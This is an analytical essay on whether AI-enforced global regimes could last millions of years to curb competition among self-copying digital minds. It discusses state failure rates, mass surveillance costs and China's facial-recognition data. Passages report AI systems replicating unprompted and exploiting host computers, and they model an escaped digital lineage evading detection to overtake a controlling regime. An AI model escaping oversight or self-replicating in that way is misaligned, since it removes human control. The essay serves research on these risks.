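# Could AI Surveillance and Enforcement Make Global Coordination Permanent?

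## Why competition among digital minds might call for a lasting authority

Since the early 2000s, a small group of philosophers and AI researchers has discussed a long-run risk from competition among digital minds, which could arise without a war or an accident. People may one day build such minds, which would run on computers and could therefore be copied, paused, reset or modified. If they compete for resources, the kinds that gain resources and copy themselves fastest will come to outnumber the rest, whatever anyone prefers. After enough of this selection, the world may look like nothing its earlier inhabitants would have chosen.

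One proposed remedy is a global authority, or a binding agreement among the major powers, that limits the competition. It would have to last far longer than any state has. Some of these writers think AI could make that possible by taking over the work of monitoring, enforcement and keeping the rules. In this report, "the regime" means any arrangement that relies on AI in this way.

### How selection would act on digital minds

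*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites three conditions for natural selection from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and the variants propagate at different rates. None of these requires genes or bodies, so software can meet them too.

Digital minds would differ most from animals in how fast they could reproduce. A human couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes a decade and a half to mature. A copied mind is an adult at once, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, estimates that a population of such minds could double in days or less. At that speed, small differences in growth rate compound quickly. If, to use invented numbers, one variant doubles every eight days and another every seven, the ratio between them doubles every 56 days. A faster variant that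 starts as one mind in a million would then be as numerous as the slower one in about three years. Hardware would run short long before that, but a shortage would limit the total population without by itself cancelling the faster variant's advantage.

Variation is hard to produce because a computer copies files exactly, and a population of exact copies cannot evolve. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, produced variation using very small language models, of at most about 1.2 million parameters. Each model wrote a program that trained its offspring, and the model's errors in writing the program served as mutations. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. Every mutation was lethal, since almost any change breaks working code. Hintze then added about a thousand bytes of comments, which the machine copies but never runs. A harmless misspelling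 appeared in the comments, and all 20 offspring of that mutant inherited it.

In further experiments, selection improved replicators of this kind and lowered their mutation rates. Unlike an organism, a language model can lower its own mutation rate to zero, which may end its evolution. It is not yet technically or economically feasible for a large model to replicate by teaching an offspring.

Copying errors are therefore a weak reason to expect fast evolution among digital minds, and deliberate change is a better one. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares Darwinian evolution with a Lamarckian kind, in which offspring inherit what their parents learned, and an agent-directed kind, in which the system also generates and selects variants of itself. When learning is effective enough, Lamarckian evolution adapts faster than Darwinian evolution, and agent-directed evolution is faster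 still. Selection can also happen without a struggle for survival. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions that developers and users discard agents that perform worse and replace them.

### Farming, and competition that nobody controls

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one that competition between actors drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. Assadi counts an outcome as chosen rather than evolutionary if the powerful parties could have bargained their way to it, even if it fully satisfies none of them.

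His historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers extracted more food from a given piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies grew larger, and when growing populations led the two to fight over land the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. After thousands of years of this nearly everyone farmed, although early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called the transition humanity's worst mistake. Assadi objects that it was no mistake, because nobody made the decision, and with Stone Age technology nobody could have coordinated a different one. (He presents this history as a plausible reading of the evidence and no more than that.)

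Today, however, many countries restrict nuclear power at some economic cost, and old constitutions and religions persist without any obvious competitive edge. Assadi answers that the present may be unusual. Incomes are far above subsistence, which leaves room for choice, and technology changes so fast that conditions shift before any set of practices has time to win out, but high incomes and rapid technological change could both end.

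Assadi objects to competition that emerges from uncoordinated actions serving no coherent purpose, but not to competition that someone instituted for a purpose. Firms can still compete for customers, and politicians for votes, in a world that people have chosen.

Biologists and philosophers have recently debated a similar distinction in AI. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry describes how the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels separate "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. Boudry thinks they overstate how close the ecosystem case is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point to AI systems that have already replicated without explicit prompting, and to others that exploited weaknesses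 in host computers to copy themselves, but they concede that none of this is yet a consequence of evolution. There is little dispute that superintelligent AIs could pose a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision, and *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical critique of the Darwinian worry, agrees. The disagreement is mostly about timing. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, note that regulators still lack a reproducible way to tell when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls.

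The breeder case is less reassuring if the breeders are competing with one another. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, attributes the selection pressure to competition among corporations and militaries. A firm may choose every trait of its AI systems, but if only some choices keep it in business, selection still acts on the firms.

### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

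This shift of selection to a higher level is central to Bostrom's 2004 paper. He first argues against the belief that evolution will keep producing good outcomes because it has already produced minds, knowledge and wealth. Observers exist only where evolution went well enough to produce them, so our own good record is weak evidence of how likely such outcomes are. A trend that was robust in the past can also reverse.

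He then describes two scenarios involving uploads, which are digital minds made by scanning a human brain. In the first, uploads outsource more and more of their mental functions to specialist modules, starting with arithmetic, then language, and eventually the running of their own lives. Uploads that don't outsource are less efficient and lose out. The result could be a rich and intricate society with no conscious beings in it. In the second, the minds stay conscious, but competition rewards nonstop repetitive work, and humor, love and play die out.

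Today's comforts do not guarantee against either. People today do not try to maximize their offspring, and average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. If uploads copied themselves freely, the population would grow faster than the economy. Even a civilization that expanded into space at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially, while unchecked copying would increase its population exponentially. Bostrom considers whether art and play might survive as costly signals of fitness, like the peacock's tail. He doubts it, partly because having an auditor inspect a mind directly would take fewer resources.

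He sees only two possible remedies. One is to prevent the unwanted kinds of mind from arising. Checking each copy could make random errors negligible, but new dispositions also come from learning, enhancement and new combinations of modules, and blocking all of these would require a static society. Some people alive now would also copy themselves without limit if they could. The other remedy is to change what the environment rewards, for instance by taxing outsourcing, subsidizing minds that live in ways we value, and banning the most dangerous types.

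A single country could pass such laws, but it would be taxing its most productive minds, so rivals without such taxes would outgrow it. The selection it had suppressed at home would then return as selection between countries. Fear of this might lead governments to drop the policy before any rival had overtaken them. Bostrom concludes that only an authority with no outside competitors could steer evolution.

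He calls such an authority a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, a note that appeared in a journal in 2006, defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Among its powers are the ability to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, internal or external, and effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It need not be a government. Bostrom's examples include:

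- a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship;
- a superintelligent machine that no one can thwart, perhaps one that enforces a few background rules and is otherwise almost unnoticeable;
- a convergence of all advanced cultures on the same basic values;
- a moral code that enforces itself.

The last of these is a code that tells its followers to favor other followers. Once enough agents have adopted it, and if they can monitor compliance, the remaining agents have an incentive to join. All these forms can solve global coordination problems.

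Bostrom does not claim that a dystopian course is the default, and he warns that a singleton might raise the risk of a global and permanent oppressive regime. The step in his argument that is easiest to resist is the one from "a country with such laws would fall behind" to "only a singleton will do", because falling behind is fatal only if those ahead can take what those behind have. Bostrom anticipates this objection and argues that even if worthwhile lives continued in safe enclaves, they would hold a shrinking share of the world's wealth while the fastest copiers claimed everything still unowned. He counts that lost opportunity as a disaster in itself. Someone who mainly wants such lives to survive somewhere can accept his description and still reject the conclusion that a singleton is needed.

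### Three conditions that could prevent it

Assadi makes room for that possibility. He names three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future.

A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a central power. Assadi's small-scale example is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey, which from the 1970s limited licenses, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved each boat one spot a day. Only the fishers themselves enforced the rules. The remaining condition, a strong defensive advantage, removes the need for coordination, because a community that no one can conquer can ignore what its competitors do. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands may have had something like this advantage until ocean navigation improved.

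If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability has a floor:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If each condition has a 50 percent chance of holding after the earlier ones have failed, the risk is at least 12.5 percent. Assadi gives no estimate of his own, but he argues that one must be very confident that at least one condition will hold before dismissing the danger. The confidence needed in each condition is a little lower than that suggests. Someone who gave each one an 80 percent chance, even after the earlier ones had failed, would put the minimum risk below 1 percent. The actual risk could be higher, because a world government might exist but fail to act, or act but fail to last. Assadi notes that a world government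 that broke up after a million years would have ruled for a tiny fraction of the time that remains for life on Earth.

### The claim that AGI could make an authority last

The remedy therefore depends on how long an authority can last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the boldest claim about this in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. With AGI, they argue, people could use digital error correction to store detailed values without loss, and could build institutions whose AI systems faithfully pursue those values. They conclude that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

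They call the result lock-in. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a given time if it was notably uncertain before then and a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. Human extinction would qualify, as would the lasting victory of one set of values among all powerful actors.

The claim is about what is feasible, and the authors say little about whether anyone will do it. They are confident that information can be preserved and that a "dominant institution", one with uncontested military and economic superiority, could keep its position. They are less certain that AI systems will adopt the intended values and keep them. The claim seems safest to them for a span of millions of years on Earth, because that is compatible with complete stagnation.

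The obvious objection is that every past attempt at a permanent order has failed or is still young. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that states have been unstable for four reasons, none of which has to persist.

Foreign intervention can end a regime. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before Germany lost the war, and Spanish conquistadors and their native allies brought down the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreign countries can also undermine a regime by example, as when the West's greater wealth and freedom weakened Soviet party members' faith in their system. Worldwide enforcement is meant to remove these threats by leaving no rival state outside the rules.

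Leaders age and die, and their successors want different things. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. However, an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer. Keeping fixed rules in AI systems that neither age nor die is meant to prevent the changes that succession brings.

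New technologies can change which institutions succeed, as when farming favored hierarchy and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. The argument is that a dominant institution could survive such shifts because no invention is likely to give a powerless faction enough of an advantage to overturn it. The institution's monitoring is supposed to prevent any faction from gaining that advantage, provided it keeps pace with those who try to evade it.

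Some internal rebellions are coups that succeed because soldiers or security forces launch them or stand aside. Others succeed even though the state's supporters stay loyal. Loyal AI enforcers are meant to rule out the first kind, and a large enough advantage in force is meant to rule out the second.

The paper says that its four causes overlap and are not exhaustive. Two of its remedies also depend on the part of the argument its authors trust least. An army of AI systems cannot mutiny for the reasons human soldiers do, but it stays loyal only if its makers have solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue its intended goals. The paper acknowledges that nobody has solved this yet.

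## How reliable a permanent authority would have to be

Invasion, succession, new technology and rebellion have ended enough states for researchers to estimate a failure rate, which is the probability that an existing state will end in the coming year. A permanent authority would need a far lower failure rate than any of these researchers have found.

### How long states and empires have lasted

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) examined 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. Their lifespans fitted an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years. This is the pattern produced by a constant failure rate, under which an empire in its two-hundredth year is as likely to end within a year as one in its twentieth.

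The sample was small and left out the last fourteen centuries. In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the past five thousand years and found a distribution of the same shape, though with a longer mean lifespan of 298 years. The median was 210 years, close to the 207 expected from an exponential distribution with that mean. A statistical test showed no significant departure from the exponential, though Ciliberti notes that this does not prove the distribution is exponential.

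Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues got a different result in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). They used survival analysis, which estimates the risk of dying at each age among those who have reached it, on 324 premodern states and, as Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) recounts, on a second database of 291. In both, the risk of ending rose for about two centuries and then stayed roughly level. A human's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), which is why few people live past 100. Because the risk for states stopped rising, a few lasted for millennia.

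These studies disagree about whether young states are safer, but in both patterns old states are no safer than young ones. The one possible exception is a study of 22 Chinese dynasties, mentioned in *The Mortality of States (MOROS)*, which found that their lifespans followed a power law. This would mean that the risk fell with age. But 22 is a small sample, and a power law fits badly with the upper limit of around 300 years for Chinese dynasties in Washington State University's account. *Cliophysics* found that the risk for some modern African polities was high at first, then level, and then rose again.

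An old empire's size is not much of a guide to when it will fall, either. In Ciliberti's data, empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they fell.

The historical rate is only a rough guide to a regime whose purpose is to keep certain rules in force. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that maintains a larger version of the 324-state database, warns that many of its dates are uncertain and that some of the endings were only changes of ruling elite. A regime's rules might survive such a change, so the data may overstate the danger. They may also understate it, because a state that abandoned its founding principles but kept its independence can still count as a survivor. According to a University of Exeter release on the Scheffer study, some societies survived crises and lasted much longer but "had to reinvent themselves in the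 process", which could be a failure for a regime with fixed rules.

A world authority with no foreign rivals could still collapse from within. In the computer simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, 30 percent of Old World states collapsed from internal crises and growing neighbors annexed the rest. Abolishing annexation and changing nothing else would therefore cut the failure rate by only about 70 percent. The largest simulated empires had few rivals able to invade them, and all collapsed from within. The model describes agrarian states with human elites, so an authority run by AI might not face the same internal crises.

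### What a million years requires

If the failure rate is a constant p per year, the chance of surviving T years is

P(survive T years) = (1 − p)^T

and the mean life is 1/p years. Arbesman's mean of 220 years therefore corresponds to a failure rate of about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, one empire in a hundred would last a thousand years.

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an authority would need a failure rate of about 0.00007 percent a year, more than 6,500 times lower. With Ciliberti's longer mean, the rate would still have to be about 4,800 times lower.

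Even odds are also a lenient standard. *AGI and Lock-in* calls an institution very stable only if it has a very high probability of persisting. For a 99 percent chance of lasting a million years, the failure rate would have to be about 70 times lower than for an even chance. A million years is also short compared with the one to two billion that complex life on Earth may have left. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, the rate would have to be a thousand times lower than for an even chance of lasting a million.

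At this level, dangers that people normally ignore start to matter. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. If that risk stayed the same, it alone would reduce an authority's chance of lasting a million years to 37 percent. The paper argues that an AI civilization would be much hardier than a human one. Biological pandemics could not infect it, and with nuclear power or a few years of stored energy it could survive the dust from an asteroid impact or a supervolcano.

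No regime could show from its record that its failure rate was this low. Three hundred years without a failure would rule out only rates above 1 percent a year, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.00007 percent a year would take more than four million years without a failure. Simulations could test a regime's AI systems many more times than real events would, but only in situations the testers had thought to include. Confidence in the regime would have to come mostly from understanding how it could fail.

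### Why the failure rate has to keep falling

A constant failure rate, however low, makes failure certain eventually. To have any chance of lasting for ever, a regime needs a rate that falls, and falls fast enough. If p₁ is the chance of ending in the first century, p₂ the chance of ending in the second after surviving the first, and so on, then

P(survive for ever) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

When each p is small, this product is close to e^−(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …). The chance of surviving forever is zero if the sum of the risks grows without limit, and above zero if the sum is finite and no single century is certain to be fatal.

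The table compares three invented regimes, each with a 10 percent chance of ending in its first century.

| Risk in later centuries | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years | Survives a million years | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 10% divided by the number of the century | 74% | 59% | 37% | 0 |
| Halves every century | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

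In the middle row, the risk is 5 percent in the second century, 3.3 percent in the third and 0.1 percent in the hundredth. The risk approaches zero, but the sum 10% × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) grows without limit, so this regime is also certain to fail eventually. Yet its chance of lasting a trillion years is still about 9 percent. Someone who cares about the next million years should therefore not reject a regime merely because it must fail at some point.

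When the risk halves every century, the risks add up to 20 percent, nearly all of it in the first few centuries. By the twelfth century, the failure rate is below the 0.00007 percent a year that a regime with a constant rate would need. But the risk has to keep halving forever. If the natural disasters in Ord's estimate added a fixed 1 in 10,000 to the risk in every century, this regime's chance of lasting a million years would drop from 81 to about 30 percent, and its chance of lasting forever would be zero.

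*AGI and Lock-in* also relies on a falling failure rate when it argues that stability can be built up gradually. A dominant actor might at first invest only enough to expect a few decades of stability, then use those decades to extend its expected lifespan to a few hundred years, and so on. Not all the technology has to exist at the start, and the founders do not have to decide immediately which values to make permanent. Once an institution has made the large fixed investments, such as central enforcement of international agreements, further stability might take few additional resources, although the paper allows that other factors could make each further gain take more.

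Permanence depends on how quickly the institution improves. In the halving example, the expected lifespan at the current level of risk doubles each century, from about 1,000 years in the first to 2,000 in the second and 4,000 in the third. In the middle row of the table, it grows by a fixed 1,000 years each century, which is too slow. Each round of investment therefore has to multiply the expected lifespan rather than add the same amount each time.

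The early stages are also the most dangerous. If "a few decades" means an average life of thirty years, and the first improvement takes thirty years, the institution has nearly a two in three chance of ending before the improvement is complete.

The paper also argues that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, we should expect it to enter one eventually. By the same reasoning, we should expect it to leave that state eventually, unless the chance of leaving falls fast enough. The argument also doesn't identify which stable state society would enter, and extinction is one of the candidates.

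### What one escape costs

A regime could also lose control without collapsing, if something it forbids grows too large to stop. Suppose a digital mind and its copies escape with a millionth of the regime's resources. Because they ignore the limits the regime places on everyone else, their resources double relative to the regime's every year. Twenty doublings multiply their share by about a million, so they would match the regime in about twenty years.

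Suppose also that the regime has a 20 percent chance of finding and destroying the lineage during each doubling. The lineage's chance of surviving all twenty doublings is then 0.8^20, or about 1.2 percent. Of 1,000 independent attempts, about 12 would succeed, and the chance that every one failed would be about 1 in 100,000.

These numbers are invented, and the chance of detection matters most. If it were 10 percent per doubling, about 120 of the 1,000 attempts would succeed. At 30 percent, the expected number of successes falls below one, and at 50 percent there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any attempt succeeds. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly argues that a serious attempt to destabilize a dominant institution would probably need many dangerous actions in sequence, each giving the institution another chance to catch the culprits. The institution could also learn from every mistake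 it noticed, which might lower its failure rate over time.

The example assumes that the regime gets one opportunity to stop the lineage per doubling, however fast the doublings come. If it instead had a 20 percent chance per year of stopping it, and the lineage doubled every month, the twenty doublings would take twenty months and about 69 percent of lineages would complete them. Monthly doubling is slow compared with Bostrom's estimate that a population of uploads could double in days.

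The result also depends on whether the chances of detection are independent. If the regime misses the lineage once because its methods cannot detect that kind of activity, it will probably miss it again at the next doubling. In the extreme case, the twenty opportunities amount to one, and 80 percent of attempts succeed. Correlation between different attempts, however, helps the regime. If all 1,000 used the same trick and succeeded or failed together, there would be a 98.8 percent chance that none got through.

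Parity may also be the wrong threshold. A lineage that could build weapons of mass destruction might threaten the regime while still tiny. One that left for unclaimed regions of space could grow unobserved, which is why *AGI and Lock-in* includes unauthorized space travel among the things a dominant institution may have to prevent. On the other hand, a regime with strong defenses might win a conflict with a lineage that had reached parity.

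In this example, the failure rate depends on how often someone tries to evade the regime. If each attempt has a 1.2 percent chance of success, the regime can face only about one attempt every 17,000 years and still have an even chance of lasting a million years. If someone tries every year, the regime needs slightly better than a 50 percent chance of detection per doubling for the same odds, and it must maintain that rate against evaders who may also improve.

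Historical data are a poor guide to failures this brief. Under CSER's stricter definition, a state has ended only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. A regime that lost control for twenty years and then recovered would not count as having ended. But those twenty years would be enough for the lineage in this example to reach parity.

### What durability does to the overall risk

If world government, strong coordination and strong defensive advantage each have a 50 percent chance, Assadi's lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future is 12.5 percent. Assadi says anyone who thinks extinction or an AI takeover might come first should scale the result down. A 20 percent chance that one or the other comes first would reduce it to 10 percent.

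This calculation counts a world government as soon as it forms. Counting only a government that lasts means multiplying its chance of forming by its chance of surviving. If a world government has a 50 percent chance of forming and, as in the halving example, an 81 percent chance of lasting forever, the chance of a permanent one is about 41 percent. The minimum risk then rises from 12.5 to about 15 percent. If the government were certain to fall eventually, the minimum would be 25 percent. The 15 and 25 percent figures assume that the other two conditions would still have their 50 percent chances after the government fell. Coordination and defensive advantage could lapse too, and if each also had only an 81 percent chance of lasting, the minimum would be about 21 percent.

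Durability matters more to someone who relies mainly on a world government. Suppose that person gives it a 90 percent chance of forming and each of the other conditions only a 10 percent chance. Assadi's formula puts their minimum risk at about 8 percent if the government is certain to last. The minimum rises to about 22 percent if the government has an 81 percent chance of lasting, and to 81 percent if it is certain to fall.

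## Monitoring people and computers

A regime can stop an escaped lineage only if it notices the lineage in time. How much it has to watch depends on what could bring it down. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant institution would have to keep others from gaining the military means to destroy it or hold it off, and stop anyone from leaving for regions of space it does not govern. It might also have to stop some ideas from spreading.

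The institution would need to do much less than watch everyone all the time. An opponent who built defenses strong enough to resist such a powerful institution would be conspicuous even without much surveillance. An attacker would have to cause destruction worldwide, because the institution would keep copies of everything important in many places. Preventing that might take extensive surveillance, but any civilization that wanted to survive would have to prevent it too. The main uncertainty in the paper is about cybersecurity, since a hack might cause worldwide damage in a centralized world but not in a divided one.

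Human dictatorships censor ideas partly because they depend on supporters who might lose faith. An institution with reliably loyal AI systems would have less reason to censor. According to the paper, it would still have reason to suppress arguments that might change the AI systems' goals, and to suppress inventions, such as a more capable kind of AI, that might threaten an institution relying on an older, more stable kind.

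The three items on this list concern an institution's own survival. A regime meant to restrain competition among digital minds must also know roughly how many minds are running, and to apply a rule like Bostrom's tax on outsourcing, it must know something about how they work inside. A person without much computing hardware can do little to break such rules, so the regime would monitor people mainly for weapons and computers for nearly everything else.

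### A camera on every person

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes what watching everyone might involve. He imagines that someone discovers an easy way to destroy a city with widely available materials. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment. States would then have to stop each plotter during the preparations.

In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions and upload continuously. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a human officer at a monitoring station. The officer can question the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. A wearer who ignores repeated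 warnings may be arrested.

People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, as in most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Abuse by the officers would be a danger in its own right, so AI systems and other people watch them to prevent it. Bostrom offers these details only as an illustration. He also mentions a partial version in which only people on a long list of suspects wear the tag.

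Bostrom suggests that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, it would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2 percent of that year's world output at market prices (roughly $88 trillion), and 0.8 percent of output measured at purchasing power (roughly $135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. His claim therefore held only on the second measure. The fair figure lies somewhere between the two, because chips and cameras sell at world prices while officers earn local wages. With today's larger economy, $140 a person would come to just under 1 percent even at market prices.

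However, the $140 is a condition, not an estimate of the system's cost. A regime that needs coverage everywhere would also have to include poor countries, where the system would take a larger share of income than the world average. In a country with an output of $1,000 a person, it would take 14 percent of national income, so richer countries would probably have to pay for it. Bostrom expects savings on courts, prisons and ordinary policing to offset some of the cost.

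### One AI watcher for each person

*AGI and Lock-in* considers more thorough monitoring, in which a loyal AI system with human-level abilities watches each person constantly. The paper says this is far more than stability would require, but discusses it to show that even the extreme version is affordable. It estimates that eight of Nvidia's A100 chips provide about as much computing power as a human brain, or more, and that renting them cost about $10 an hour in 2022.

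At that price, a watcher costs $87,600 a year. Eight billion of them would cost about $700 trillion, or seven times world output in 2022. They would also need about 25 terawatts of electricity, roughly seven times what the world generates.

For the bill to fall to 1 percent of output, the price of computing would have to fall by a factor of about 700. The paper reports that it has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. If r is the factor per decade, the wait in years is

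10 × ln(700) / ln(r)

This gives about 37 years at the slow rate and a little over 11 at the fast one, counting from 2022 and assuming the economy does not grow.

By 2025, cloud companies commonly rented out Nvidia's faster H100 chip for $2 to $3 an hour. Two and a half H100s roughly match eight A100s, so computing power for one watcher cost about $6 an hour. The worldwide bill had fallen to about $430 trillion, between three and four times world output. That pace of decline is close to the slow end of the historical range, though the two rental prices may not be on the same terms. From 2025, the remaining fall would take between 10 and 33 years.

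Besides the historical trend, the paper relies on the expectation that AGI will speed up technological progress and make the world much richer, and that AI systems will by default far outnumber people. Watching every human would then take only a small fraction of the world's productive capacity.

That answer works less well for watching digital minds. If each mind needed a watcher that used as much computing power as it did, half of all computing power would go to surveillance, and the watchers would have to multiply as fast as the minds. A watcher might also fail to understand what a more capable mind was doing. The paper concludes that a dominant institution might have to keep its AI among the most advanced, possibly by banning any system better than its own.

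For people, this arrangement differs greatly from the Panopticon. At the 2022 price, Bostrom's $140 would buy 14 hours of a watcher's time a year, or a little over two minutes a day. A system on his budget therefore needs cheap software to choose which two minutes the watcher sees.

### False alarms and missed plotters

Suppose one person in a million is plotting mass destruction, and the software wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent people each year. In a population of a million, it would flag about 1,000 innocent people and, if it misses no plotters, one plotter. Worldwide, it would flag more than 8 million innocent people a year to find about 8,200 plotters.

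A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent a year is very low for continuous monitoring. If the software checks each person once a minute, it makes about 526,000 checks per person a year. To stay within 0.1 percent, it could raise a false alarm in only about two of every billion checks.

Bostrom expects that after the ruin of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Jailing everyone flagged in this example would mean jailing a thousand innocent people for every plotter. But an alarm need not lead straight to prison, and the officers in his scheme are there to clear the innocent. If they cleared 99 percent of them, only ten innocent people would remain for each plotter. However, if the software sent the officers just one hour of footage per person per year, reviewing it would take about 4.5 million full-time staff.

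Bostrom also suggests sending anonymized footage to 100 random citizens and passing it to the authorities if at least ten find it suspicious. If each citizen judges independently and finds 5 percent of innocent footage suspicious, the panel would clear about 97 percent of innocent people. If each finds 10 percent suspicious, it would clear only 45 percent. A small increase in how nervous people are could therefore make this second check fail, and people would probably be most nervous after an attack.

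The regime could avoid most false alarms by requiring stronger suspicion before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more plotters, and missed plotters threaten its durability more than false alarms do. If each of the 8,200 plotters had an independent chance of ending the regime, the regime would have to keep that chance below one in ten billion to have even odds of lasting a million years, which no plausible system of cameras and officers could do.

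A lasting regime would therefore have to make sure that no single plot could destroy it, for instance by keeping copies of itself in many places. A government might still want the Panopticon because it could save cities, but the regime's survival would depend much more on the copies.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

China has the most extensive working example of AI surveillance, though it falls well short of the Panopticon. *Tyranny of City Brain* describes Skynet, a national network of 20 million cameras that detects and recognizes vehicles and pedestrians. So many cameras are of limited use unless the footage is monitored. Without AI, this would require two million officers on duty at every moment if each could follow ten cameras.

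In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether such technology reduces unrest. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 and matched them with government purchasing records, including about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI.

Police buy this technology in response to unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. When a prefecture's unrest rose by one standard deviation, its AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects unrest but which police can't control.

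Weather alone predicted unrest poorly, but on days when unrest had broken out elsewhere in China, storms or poor visibility could affect whether people in a given place joined in. The researchers used a statistical method to select the best predictors from 18 weather variables and their combinations. They then tested whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where the police had already bought more AI.

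One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. When surveillance cameras were bought alongside the AI, the paper reports a reduction of half, though its coefficients suggest it may have been somewhat more. Cameras alone had no such effect, which fits the point about unwatched footage.

Two checks make other explanations less likely. AI bought by other parts of local government, such as schools and hospitals, did not weaken the effect of the weather, so better-run or more modern local governments do not seem to explain the result. Past unrest did not weaken the effect of the weather either. A year after buying the technology, police departments also hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

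The basic estimate for AI alone is significant only at the 10 percent level, though it reaches the usual 5 percent level after an adjustment for population. In the analysis that combines AI with cameras, places with more of both had more unrest in average weather, possibly because unrest had led them to buy the equipment. The study shows most clearly that protest became less responsive to a particular kind of trigger, but it does not show that the technology lowered total unrest by a quarter or a half.

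Beraja and colleagues also found that the purchases helped the industry. Within two years of winning a first police contract after local unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 percent, and some of these were for commercial customers. Such companies were also about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which unrest leads the government to buy AI, and the purchases lead to better AI, which strengthens the government. If a global regime could sustain a cycle like this, its monitoring would keep improving, which is necessary for its failure rate to keep falling.

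### From fewer protests to a longer life

Weakening protest over a few quarters is very different from keeping a government in power for centuries. The study covered one national regime over seven years, and the regime did not fall. At 95 percent confidence, that rules out only failure rates above about 35 percent a year. The study does not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

Protest is also only one of the ways regimes end. The study did not examine coups, succession or foreign war, and its data come mostly from local incidents that may never have threatened the national government. Beraja and colleagues also mention an argument that news of local unrest helps Beijing learn what local officials would rather hide. If so, a government that prevents protests loses some of its information about what is going wrong.

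More recent work covers how surveillance has spread more than how long it keeps governments in power. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network, which found that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance. Nigeria alone had spent more than $470 million. That is about $2 per Nigerian in total, much less than Bostrom's $140 a year. In Russia, according to The Insider, the authorities compare people's phone locations with facial-recognition footage, combining two partial records into a fuller one without putting a tag on anyone.

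*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, one each from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They include American license-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans and a Chinese policing platform. The paper identifies features that enabled authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies. One was that users did not properly follow the rules for human oversight, which made the oversight worthless. Bostrom's scheme could fail in the same way, because it relies on human officers to correct the software. The comparison draws on public documents about deliberately chosen systems, and it does not measure whether any government became more secure.

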